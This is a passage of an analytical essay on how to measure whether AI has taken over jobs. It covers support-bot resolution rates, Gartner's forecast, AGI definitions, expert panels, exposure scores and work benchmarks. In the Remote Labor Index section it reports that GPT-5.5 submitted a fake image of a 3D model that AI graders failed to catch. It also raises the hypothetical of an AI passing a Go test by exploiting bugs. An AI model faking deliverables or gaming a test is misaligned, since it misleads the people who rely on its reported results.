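Intercom puts that rate at 67% on average. In January 2025, a user reported a confirmed resolution rate of close to 30% in the Intercom customer forum thread *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, after the user's company kept Fin away from people whose requests it couldn't handle. The two figures come from different companies and dates, but suppose one company with 10,000 conversations had both rates, and that Fin also handed over 800 cases under set procedures.

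| What counts | Cases | Share | Bill at $0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer confirmed | 3,000 | 30% | $2,970 |
| Confirmed or went silent | 6,700 | 67% | $6,633 |
| Confirmed, went silent or handed over | 7,500 | 75% | $7,425 |

The seller gains $4,455 and a better advertisement from the widest definition. The buyer's finance department should object but may not push hard, because a doubtful 99-cent charge is still cheaper than a reply from an employee. The buyer's executives may even prefer the higher number if they have promised investors an AI-run support desk. In that case both parties to the contract gain from the wider definition, and the person whose problem remains unsolved has no say in what gets counted.

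Zendesk, a rival, uses a stricter test for its automated resolutions. The conversation must stay closed for 72 hours, and a second AI check must confirm that the issue was addressed, according to *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90%* (Tutova, 2026). But under its newest plan, Zendesk charges for any eligible issue resolved in a conversation, "whether by AI, a human, or both". Those invoices will show how many customers got help but not how much of the work AI did. A question that relies on invoices should define a resolved case at the start, because the seller can change its definition before the question's deadline.

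### Gartner's $15 trillion

The best-known forecast of spending through AI agents comes from Gartner (2025). It predicted that by 2028 "90% of B2B buying will be AI agent intermediated", and that this would push over $15 trillion of spending between businesses through "AI agent exchanges". Gartner's press release defines neither phrase and gives no starting figure or data source.

"Intermediated" could mean that AI drew up a list of suppliers, negotiated the price, placed the order or paid the bill. Reaching 90% might be easy if asking a chatbot to compare three suppliers counts, but it would be extraordinary if AI must commit the money without approval. The 90% could refer to purchases, companies or dollars, and the $15 trillion could be an annual or a cumulative total. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of that year.

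The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. If $15 trillion were 90% of all buying between businesses, the total would be about $16.7 trillion. World output is more than $100 trillion a year, and firms buy roughly as much from one another. Gartner wrote "over" $15 trillion, so the numbers don't contradict each other, but either most intermediated buying would bypass the exchanges or the 90% doesn't refer to dollars.

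Other writers have strengthened Gartner's forecast in repeating it. Digital Commerce 360 wrote that AI agents will handle 90% of these purchases, and *AI Agents Will Run 90% of B2B Buying by 2028* (Fjeld, 2026) makes the stronger claim in its headline. If most buyers in 2028 used AI to find suppliers but still signed the orders themselves, Gartner could call its forecast correct even though most people who had read only the headline would call it wrong.

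Other forecasts don't narrow the range. IBTimes UK's *B2B Agentic Commerce Is Already Five Years Old* compares Gartner's figure with McKinsey's forecast of $3 trillion to $5 trillion by 2030, which is mostly consumer spending, and with another forecast of about $144 billion by 2029. Gartner's figure is the highest, at more than 100 times the lowest, but the forecasters may be counting different transactions rather than disagreeing about AI.

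A version that could be resolved would need a narrower population and a test of whether an employee approved each order. For example, of the total value of purchase orders that a named group of companies issues in 2028, what percentage will come from orders where AI chose the supplier and price and no employee opened the order before it was issued? Someone would have to recruit the companies and pay an auditor to sample their approval logs, since the suppliers' invoices would look the same either way.

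## Asking judges whether AI could replace the staff

A company can meet almost any numerical threshold in a question without AI having "taken over" in the sense people mean. It can raise AI's share of tasks by counting easy invoices, or cut its headcount by hiring an outside call centre. Software engineering provides a real example. According to Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI probably wrote most of the code that engineers at the AI company Anthropic committed in late 2025, yet they reported working only 20% to 40% faster.

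Precise rules can also fail in ways their writers don't foresee. Some question writers wanted to ask when AI could learn to play the board game Go at the highest professional rank with much less computing power. Winning half its games against a program of that rank would be a clear test, but an AI could pass by exploiting bugs in the program. They suggested that someone might have to judge, without a precise rule, whether an AI had met the standard.

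The alternative is to ask people who know the work whether the employer would lose anything by using AI in place of the staff. Judges can weigh quality, cost, checking time and rare disasters together, and they can spot a trick that nobody thought to forbid. They can also ignore the last remaining employee if the company keeps that person only because the law requires it. They assess what AI could do, whether or not the company uses it.

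### What the AI has to match

Forecasters have written several definitions of this kind, with very different standards. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. They asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an inherent advantage.

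The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, applies a similar idea to coding. Its "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026)). This definition compares losing the engineers with losing the AI, so an AI can meet it without being able to replace the engineers. Suppose engineers working with AI produce 100 units of software a month, AI alone would produce 6 and engineers alone would produce 5. The AI would qualify, even though firing the engineers would cut output by 94%. The forecasters expect AI to handle the full range of coding tasks by the time it qualifies, but their one-sentence definition doesn't require it.

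The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that can do most kinds of mental work, as a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, the system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, judged by 2025 performance.

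| Definition | Whom AI must beat | How much of the work | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey | Human workers | Every task | Below the workers' cost |
| Automated coder | All of a company's software engineers, working without AI | Coding | Whatever the company would accept |
| Institute's AGI | A professional better than 90% of their peers in 2025 | 90% of non-physical tasks in each occupation | Up to five times human labour |

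The cost limits matter a great deal for a claim about one job function. If a bookkeeper costs $30 an hour and AI does the same work for $90, the AI meets the institute's cost test, but no employer would switch to save money. AI could also meet the 90% threshold and the firm would still need bookkeepers, if every bookkeeper's job includes one task in ten that AI can't do. Beating the 90th percentile, however, is more than an employer needs, because most of the staff AI would replace aren't that good.

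Vague predictions can also be turned into replacement tests. In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that by early 2027 AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research translated this into work that such an AI could take over, including AI research and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. It is much easier to check whether AI could do an office job than whether it is as clever as a Nobel laureate.

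### How wording moves the dates

The 2023 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues is outdated as a forecast, but it remains the best evidence that wording matters. They asked some respondents when machines could do all tasks and others when machines could do all occupations. An occupation counted as automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

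These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The chance of automating all occupations by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the chance of automating all tasks. The gap was more than 60 years in each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have made them more cautious. Some may also have pictured physical work, or forgotten the instruction to ignore adoption.

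The form of the answer also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the years by which the chance of automation would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The others gave the chance of automation within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For machines doing every task, the 50% point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. By comparison, the combined date became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and asking about occupations instead of tasks changed it by 69 years.

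In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, AI Impacts, the research group behind the surveys, proposed pooling the answers to the two questions. That would stop readers from quoting only the earlier date, but the pooled date would answer neither question. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its *FAQ* still listed the results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

The newest large set of answers comes from the institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026. The median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates are close to the 2023 survey's 2047, but that means little because the institute's definition of AGI, unlike that survey's, allows AI to cost more than people and to fail at a tenth of the tasks.

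The 2026 medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. If one person held all the median views, the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. It would reach 50% when the conditional forecast reached 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts' conditional forecast is 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so that would happen in about 2057. A footnote to the institute's article gives another definition, under which AI must beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks, so anyone quoting "AGI by 2050" has to choose a definition.

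Who is asked can matter more than how the question is worded. In another survey, forecasters gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They expected this 20 years sooner than the institute's milestone, even though it is harder to reach. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the group roughly as junior AI professionals who think advanced AI could have terrible consequences. Their forecasts of AI's 2025 scores on research benchmarks were mostly accurate, which is a reason to take them seriously, but predicting a benchmark score a year ahead is much easier than predicting when AI will replace every office worker.

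### How a panel would reach a verdict

A panel could settle questions for which no dataset exists. Some question writers have proposed a "resolution council", a standing group that would research a question and announce its best estimate. They suggested using one to decide, for example, when AI would generate most of the design in at least 15% of new US patents. A council is safer than leaving the decision to the question's author because several people share it. The question writers also noted that if the council knows no more than the forecasters, as with the chance that a future AI system causes a catastrophe, its verdict is just another forecast.

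Who appoints the judges matters most when money depends on their decision, as it did in the agreement Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025. If OpenAI declared that it had built AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. An earlier agreement reportedly tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits, which a popular product could earn without replacing any workers.

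An expert panel is a better test than profits, but the announcement didn't specify who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see, or how many had to agree. OpenAI stood to gain if the panel verified AGI and Microsoft if it didn't, so both had a reason to fight over those details. The companies could also rewrite the contract and drop the panel, so predicting when it would verify AGI partly meant predicting how they would negotiate.

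If a company claims that AI has taken over its support desk, the company could nominate three judges, people who doubt the claim could nominate another three, and those six could choose three more. No judge should own shares in the company or its AI supplier. Some should have managed support desks, because someone who has only read about the work won't know what the staff do between customer messages.

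The panel also needs a voting rule. Suppose three judges apply the institute's definition, which has a performance test and a cost test. One thinks AI passes only the performance test, another only the cost test, and the third both. AI passes each test by two votes to one, but only one judge thinks it meets the whole definition. The panel's answer is "yes" if it votes on each test separately and "no" if it votes on the whole definition. The institute's forecasting question is whether more than half of its panel will agree that AGI exists, which is a vote on the whole definition.

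Judges should compare actual work without knowing who did it. An auditor could draw 400 recent customer requests at random, have both the AI and an experienced employee answer each one, and put the answers into the same format. If the two are equally good, judges should prefer the AI's answer about half the time, and with 400 requests the result would usually fall between 45% and 55%. The auditor should also ask the judges to guess which answers came from the AI. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed and their preferences may reflect what they think of AI.

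A blind comparison can't cover everything an employer might lose. Suppose AI makes a mistake costing $100,000 once in every 10,000 cases. That costs an average of $10 per case, but a sample of 400 cases would usually contain no such mistake. The judges would also need the full record of serious incidents, and they would have to ask what the staff do besides answering messages, such as warning engineers about a faulty product.

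Redwood Research expects employees of AI companies to find it relatively easy to tell whether AI can automate AI research, but says that if the companies don't release their best systems, outsiders may have to wait to find out. The institute's definition counts only systems on sale, so its panel could truthfully vote "no" while a company used a better system internally.

### Disagreement and drifting standards

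Informed people disagree even about what AI does now. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* compares several estimates of how much AI speeds up software engineers. Anthropic's staff estimated a speedup of about 4 times in an April 2026 internal survey. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, uses 2 times.

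These differences can change a forecast by more than a year. Kokotajlo expects the automated coder to arrive when AI makes engineers 20 times faster, and he assumes that the gain, meaning the speed-up minus 1, doubles every five months:

Months to go = 5 × log₂(19 / (current speed-up − 1))

His own starting estimate of 2 gives 21 months, the Anthropic staff's estimate gives 13, and METR's higher figure gives 33. The forecasters may also change their views quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November update, in whose title they predict that the "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration of AI progress, will probably come in 2027 "after all".

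The institute found a similar disagreement when its 2025 survey asked panellists to compare the world in 2030 with three written scenarios. In the slowest scenario, AI can resolve most customer complaints for a company that adds it to its support team and do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. In a reply to the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, one of the report's authors said that some people thought this had already happened. A commenter there found that view "crazy". If judges can't agree on whether AI has already reached a standard, changing the date in the question won't resolve their disagreement.

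Judges' backgrounds can also influence their answers. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years sooner than the other respondents did. An organiser could therefore change the forecast, and perhaps eventually the verdict, by inviting different people.

Standards are also likely to rise as people get used to better AI. A reply that impressed a judge in 2023 may look clumsy in 2030. Employees who use AI themselves will also be harder for it to outperform. The institute's definition deals with this second problem by comparing AI with workers' performance in 2025, but judges would have to remember how good workers were then.

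Regrading old work samples would help show whether judges' standards have changed. Suppose a panel in 2026 accepts 80% of the staff's answers. A panel in 2030 accepts 70% of AI's answers, but only 65% of the staff's 2026 answers, which it grades without knowing their age. The judges have become stricter, and AI has overtaken the 2026 staff even though its acceptance rate is below their original 80%. Organisers would need to store the old answers now, along with the product information that judges need to grade them.

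### When forecasters predict the judges

When a panel's verdict settles a question, forecasters have to predict the verdict. This lets an organiser reward accurate forecasts about things that no dataset records, but it can also make the forecasts hard to interpret, as the institute found with its three scenarios. It asked forecasters what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average answer for the fastest scenario was 23%, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance that the scenario would happen.

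The share of the panel expected to choose a scenario is different from the probability of that scenario. A panellist who was certain that 23% of colleagues would choose the fast scenario would answer 23%. So might a panellist who saw a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone would choose it, and otherwise expected no one to. The critic compared the question to asking what share of volcanologists will say in 2050 that a particular volcano has erupted. The sensible answer is close to 0% or 100%, and neither is the probability of an eruption. The institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the fast scenario.

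The critic's objection doesn't rule out asking people about other people's views. A commenter on *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that researchers often ask such questions to get more honest answers, since people may attribute to others an opinion they would rather not admit to. But if the organiser wants to report a probability, it has to ask for one.

The institute's 2026 question does ask for a probability, that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. It still measures when people will agree, which may be long after AI has reached the standard. A panellist who expects AI to qualify in 2035 and colleagues to take ten years to accept it should answer 2045. The panel's membership will also change over the decades, so today's panellists are predicting the votes of people not yet appointed.

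Organisers could separate the two by asking each forecaster for two dates, one for when AI will meet the definition and one for when most of the panel will say it has. Only the second can be scored, but a wide gap between them would show that the forecast depends heavily on the judges.

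## Whether ability counts, or only actual use

A panel of judges could conclude that AI is able to replace a company's support staff while the company still employs all of them. People who agree on these facts could still disagree about whether AI has taken over the company's support, because some would judge by what AI can do and others by what work the employer has handed over to it.

People who favour measuring ability point out that use depends on much besides how good AI is, such as contracts, cautious lawyers and managers who dislike the software. AI also tends to be able to do a job before employers use it for that job, so measuring ability gives workers and governments more warning. Outsiders can test ability too, because the leading AI companies sell most of their systems, whereas the evidence of use is in employers' private records.

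People who favour counting only actual use reply that "taken over" describes something that has happened, and that a test of ability can leave out part of the job without anyone noticing. In a review of methods for predicting automation, the research group Epoch AI treats successful automation of a task as the strongest sign that the task can be automated.

In some markets, use follows ability so quickly that it hardly matters which one is measured. Epoch AI's review cites a study of Google's move to AI translation in 2016 and 2017. The value of online translators' work in the affected language pairs soon fell by about 30% relative to other pairs, mostly in routine jobs. In most occupations the gap between ability and use is much wider, and the evidence people cite for a takeover usually concerns ability.

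### How to build an exposure score

Economists estimate what AI could do across the whole economy with exposure scores. They start with a list of an occupation's tasks, usually from the Occupational Information Network, a US Labor Department database. They rate each task, weight it by its importance or the time it takes, and add up the results:

Exposure = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

The weights work as they do in a task share, and rᵢ is the rating of task i. On the most widely used scale, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2023, the rating depends on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least halve the time a task takes. A task gets 1 if the model alone could do this, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise.

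A support representative's job might look like this, with invented weights and ratings:

| Task | Share of time | Rating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer written questions about orders | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| Issue refunds in the company's system | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Handle complaints by phone | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Inspect returned goods | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.65 |

A score of 0.65 doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job. If AI exactly halves the time for every exposed task, the representative still works 55% of the old hours, assuming somebody has built the extra software. Without that software, only the written questions go faster, and the representative works 80% of the old hours. Even an occupation with the maximum score of 1 might need half its old hours.

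### Scores from 2013 to 2026

Frey and Osborne produced the first famous estimate of this kind in 2013, before language models were widely used. They asked AI researchers whether machines could fully automate each of 70 occupations, then extended the answers to other occupations using nine skill ratings, covering areas such as manual dexterity, creativity and social intelligence. They estimated that about half of US employment was at high risk of automation, and journalists and politicians repeated the figure for years.

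Other economists objected that machines usually take over tasks and leave the rest of the occupation in place. When Arntz and colleagues repeated the estimate in 2016 by rating tasks, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9% across the rich countries of the OECD. The technology was much the same in both estimates, so most of the difference came from rating tasks instead of whole occupations.

Eloundou and colleagues went back to individual tasks and replaced full automation with the halving test, which is easier to apply. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and people familiar with the technology both rated the tasks, with similar results. The most exposed occupations included mathematicians, accountants and journalists.

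Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the method. The International Labour Organization's 2025 index rates tasks on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, calibrated with worker surveys and expert panels. Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) bases its measure on conversations with the company's Copilot assistant. Manning and Aguirre (2026) combine exposure with "adaptive capacity", or how easily workers who lost their jobs could move to others. Their score is useful for deciding whom to help, but two occupations with identical work could get different scores because the workers in one have fewer alternatives. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) rates tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and feedback.

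Two economists at Anthropic, Massenkoff and McCrory, tried to combine ability and use in a single score in March 2026. Their "observed exposure" starts from Eloundou's ratings but counts a task only if people use Claude, Anthropic's AI, for it often enough in their work. A task gets full weight if the logs show Claude doing it alone, and half if they show Claude helping a person do it. In the support example, if the logs showed Claude helping people write answers about orders and little else, observed exposure would be 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20, compared with 0.65 for ability alone.

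Actual use of AI can fall far short of its ability. Language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but observed use of Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. About 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no coverage.

This measure can also miss use of AI systems other than Claude. Eloundou's raters gave the top score to authorising drug refills, and Massenkoff and McCrory note that they hadn't seen Claude do it. Doctronic's system in Utah already prepares prescription renewals, but Anthropic's logs would include this work only if Doctronic used Claude.

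### How far the scores agree

Scores meant to measure exposure to AI can rank occupations very differently. Epoch AI compared several from before ChatGPT and found that no AI-focused score explained more than 8% of the variation in another. Some pairs had no relationship.

Newer scores agree more closely. In *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a score for exposure to language models and an older general AI index have a correlation of 0.83, so each explains about 69% of the variation in the other (0.83²). *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compares Eloundou's scores with Anthropic's observed exposure for 756 occupations and reports a correlation of 0.64, or about 41% of the variation. The second correlation probably overstates their independent agreement, because Anthropic used Eloundou's ratings as an input. Agreement is also weak evidence of accuracy if every team starts from the same task lists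 and the same idea of what language models are good at.

Researchers increasingly ask AI models to do the rating, and the choice of model changes the results. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* had three models rate the same 17,951 combinations of occupation and task. They largely agreed on the order of occupations but not on the overall level of exposure. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026) describes another test, in which three leading models applied Eloundou's instructions word for word. The highest average exposure was 3.6 times the lowest. The answer to a forecasting question about whether "half of all tasks" will be exposed by 2030 would therefore depend mainly on the choice of rater. A question about which of two occupations is more exposed would depend less on that choice.

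Even a good score for an occupation may not describe a particular job. Ledingham and colleagues extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts and averaged eight AI models' ratings of the tasks' exposure to AI. Differences among the tasks within each role accounted for 65% of the variation in exposure, and profession and grade together for only 4%. Two officials with the same title and rank can therefore have very different exposure. Anyone using a national score to judge one company's support desk would be assuming that its staff do the standard list of tasks.

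Another weakness of scores based on chat logs is that they depend on who uses the chatbot. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, calculate that computing and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of US employment but produce 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its business channel. Food preparation workers hold 8.8% of jobs and produce 0.7% of conversations. A low score for cooks may mean that AI can't do their work, or only that they don't use Claude.

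Yin and Ogut changed only the source of the conversations, keeping the task ratings, employment data and statistical method the same. The estimated link between exposure and employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9 across ten versions. Switching from Claude's consumer channel to its business channel reversed the sign of the link, so two researchers using data from the same company could disagree on whether exposed occupations lost or gained jobs.

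### What has predicted employment

An exposure score could measure ability well and still forecast employment poorly. In *Reassessing the impact of artificial intelligence on employment*, Handel (2026) compared Frey and Osborne's numbers and the modest changes projected by the BLS with actual employment from 2010 to 2023, and the evidence strongly favoured the BLS. But Frey and Osborne had asked whether machines could do the work, not whether employers would use them, so it was a mistake to read their figure as a forecast of job losses.

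Massenkoff and McCrory note that economists once classed about a quarter of US jobs as vulnerable to moving abroad, but a decade later most of those jobs had kept growing at a healthy rate.

Official projections have a better record, though how much better depends on the test. In its *Occupational Projections Evaluation*, the BLS reports that it correctly projected growth or decline for 86% of occupational groups between 2014 and 2024. In an expanding economy, however, a forecaster who predicted growth for every group would also be right most of the time. The Indicator from Planet Money (2026), a radio programme, put the BLS's success rate at nearly 70%. It also reported that the third of occupations with the strongest projections grew by an average of 57% over two decades, compared with 12% for the third with the weakest.

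It is less clear whether the BLS's experts forecast better than a simple trend line. Massenkoff studied the official outlook's record in *How predictable is job destruction?* (October 2025). In later work at Anthropic, he and McCrory say the government's forecasts got the direction of change right but added little to extrapolating past trends. The Indicator, however, reported a measurable improvement over trends.

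BLS projections are least reliable about the size of changes. *How unpredictable is technology's impact on the job market?* (Heppner, 2025) found that they had understated the total shift in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three. The BLS projected 23% growth for data scientists, but actual growth was 553%. Projecting the right direction does little to settle a claim that AI will replace most of an occupation, because a projected decline counts as correct whether employment falls by 5% or 90%.

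Anthropic's observed exposure is weakly linked to the BLS's job growth projections. For every 10 percentage points of additional coverage, projected growth to 2034 is 0.6 points lower, while Eloundou's ratings alone have no link. Yin and Ogut found that the association shrinks by 45% after adjusting the data on Claude's users to match the workforce. A match between a score and a projection is agreement between two forecasts and doesn't test either against what happened.

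Researchers have only begun to compare exposure to AI with actual outcomes. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in highly exposed occupations. Young people started jobs in those occupations at a rate 14% lower than in 2022, but the drop was barely distinguishable from chance.

The British data are more informative because Ledingham and colleagues measured exposure from adverts published before ChatGPT, then tracked hiring. They compared 949 combinations of department, profession and grade. Exposure made little difference in the first year after ChatGPT's release. In the second year, a typical group whose exposure was one standard deviation higher advertised 10.4% fewer posts. The delay fits the view that use follows ability, but the researchers couldn't see whether departments had adopted AI, and they don't claim that AI caused the fall. Slower hiring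 also doesn't show that AI has taken over a function.

### Tests of finished work

Exposure scores may cover tasks that nobody has asked AI to do. A more direct approach is to give AI a piece of work and judge the result.

OpenAI's GDPval measures ability with tasks that professionals in 44 occupations wrote from their own work. Other professionals compare AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. GPT-5.2 reached parity with the experts, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for its later GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article by EconoTimes, so GDPval results don't show how far the newest models have moved beyond parity.

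If AI matches experts on realistic tasks from 44 occupations, we would expect those occupations to have changed more than they have. One explanation is that companies are slow to adopt AI. In his February 2026 article, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives more weight to another, that the test overstates AI's ability. Test designers need tasks they can grade quickly and repeatedly, so they choose clear, self-contained ones, while real jobs are full of unclear instructions and missing context.

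Ho checked this by giving AI three pieces of his own work, so an employer's caution could not limit its use. Claude rebuilt an interactive economic model as a working website, but many of its numbers were wrong. It also wrote an article, which still had so many small errors after about forty comments that Ho would rather have started again. ChatGPT copied an article into the publishing system but made up the footnotes. Three tasks from one researcher are a small sample, and he spent less than an hour on each, but the AI failed at them for lack of ability.

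Ho expected AI to have a 50% chance of succeeding at each task between late 2027 and early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because he would move on to whatever AI still couldn't do. He warns that people who reduce a job to a single task and forecast when AI will manage it will usually predict automation too early.

Epoch AI later turned his experiment into a regular test based on its staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models, including two newer versions, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. Meeting 65% of the criteria doesn't mean that 65%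 of the work is usable, since somebody still has to rewrite an article that satisfies two-thirds of an editor's requirements but contains invented facts.

The Remote Labor Index is a harder test than GDPval. The research organisation Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that clients had commissioned from freelancers in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. Epoch AI puts the total at more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects in which the AI's work would satisfy a reasonable client.

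The best AI agent scored 2.5% when *Remote Labor Index* appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, according to The Decoder, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. More capable models have come out since.

The jump is real, but part of it comes from the test conditions. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the testers added a second AI agent that checked the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others. Since the average project was worth about $600, either limit leaves AI much cheaper than the freelancer. US export controls interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects, but even if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

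Whether AI appears able to do a job can depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 4.6 probably beat human experts on GDPval, yet it completed only 4.17% of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both tests used professional work and human judges. But GDPval covers office occupations, where much of the work is documents, while the index includes many projects that need specialised design software and produce several kinds of files. Someone who asks whether AI "can do professional work" has to say which professions and how complete the job must be.

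The index has limits as a measure of takeover. It counts every project equally, whether it took a freelancer two hours or a hundred. Its projects are self-contained, so it leaves out work in which the client changes the brief halfway through. It also depends on human graders, who are slow and expensive. The Center for AI Safety tried AI graders instead, but they overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one case, GPT-5.5 had submitted a fake image of a 3D model, and a grader could detect the fake only by opening the model.

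*Work at the Frontier*, a separate study OpenAI published with the freelance marketplace Upwork in November 2026, provides evidence on what clients are buying. It describes demand shifting between types of work, and larger budgets and more hours for projects that involve AI. These are changes in what people pay freelancers to do. They don't measure how many projects clients now give to AI without hiring anyone, the figure that would correspond to the index's 16.1%.

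### Where the experts part

A large survey suggests that ability is not the main uncertainty, because forecasters would still disagree even with better tests of what AI can do. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026.

The survey described three levels of AI ability in 2030 and told respondents that employers might be slow to adopt it. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, the moderate one 47% and the slow one 39%.

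Respondents then forecast economic outcomes for each scenario, and economists expected even the rapid one to change work less than its description suggests. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was 6% in the rapid scenario and 5% in the other two. In the rapid scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in early 2025 to about 59% by 2030 and 55% by 2050. They also expected generative AI to assist 24% of work hours in 2030, compared with 8% in the slow scenario. That implies people would still work about three-quarters of their hours without AI, though the measure leaves out work that AI does alone.

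Economists' forecasts for 43 occupational groups also had no visible relationship with Eloundou's exposure scores. The economists expected clerks to decline and care workers to grow, but they weren't generally gloomier about more exposed occupations.

To find out why forecasts differed, Karger and colleagues split the variation into three parts: each person's own uncertainty, disagreement about what will happen at a given level of AI ability, and disagreement about which level AI will reach. The table shows the results for economists.

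| Forecast | Own uncertainty | Disagreement about outcomes at a given ability | Disagreement about ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 83.6% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 80.3% | 19.4% | 0.3% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2030 | 88.2% | 11.6% | 0.2% |
| Share of adults in the labour force, 2050 | 60.2% | 39.7% | 0.2% |

On these figures, two economists who disagree about jobs in 2050 would still mostly disagree if they knew exactly how good AI would be in 2030. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who wrote that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics".

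The result is probably right in direction but too lopsided. The calculation has only two levels of ability, "rapid" and everything else. If one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, it counts their disagreement as one about outcomes, although it is about ability. It does the same with disagreements unrelated to AI, such as how quickly the population will age. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that two people could choose the same scenario and picture different machines, though respondents' written explanations suggested that this was uncommon. They also suspect that some forecasters stayed too close to the historical data on the screen. Still, these problems would have to be very large to reverse the finding, because the ratios are 50 to 1 or more.

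Metaculus's Labor Automation Forecasting Hub, which predicts employment by occupation, gives two examples of how forecasters go from what AI can do to how much it will be used. Teachers have high exposure scores because AI is good at explaining, writing and marking. Forecasters expect only a mild decline in their numbers because they think parents and schools will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers have low scores because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to displace more of them by 2035.

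The score for teachers may be right about what AI can do, but it leaves out what customers want. Warehouse workers are threatened by robots, whereas their score rates language-based AI. The Hub expects the number of lawyers, financial specialists, sales representatives and software developers to decline, which agrees with the scores. But Metaculus used published exposure research to choose which occupations to cover, and its forecasters can read the same research, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Nobody will know until 2035 whether the forecasters were right to depart from the scores for teachers and warehouse workers.

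### What each kind of evidence can settle

Much of the argument over ability and use comes from applying evidence to a question that it can't answer.
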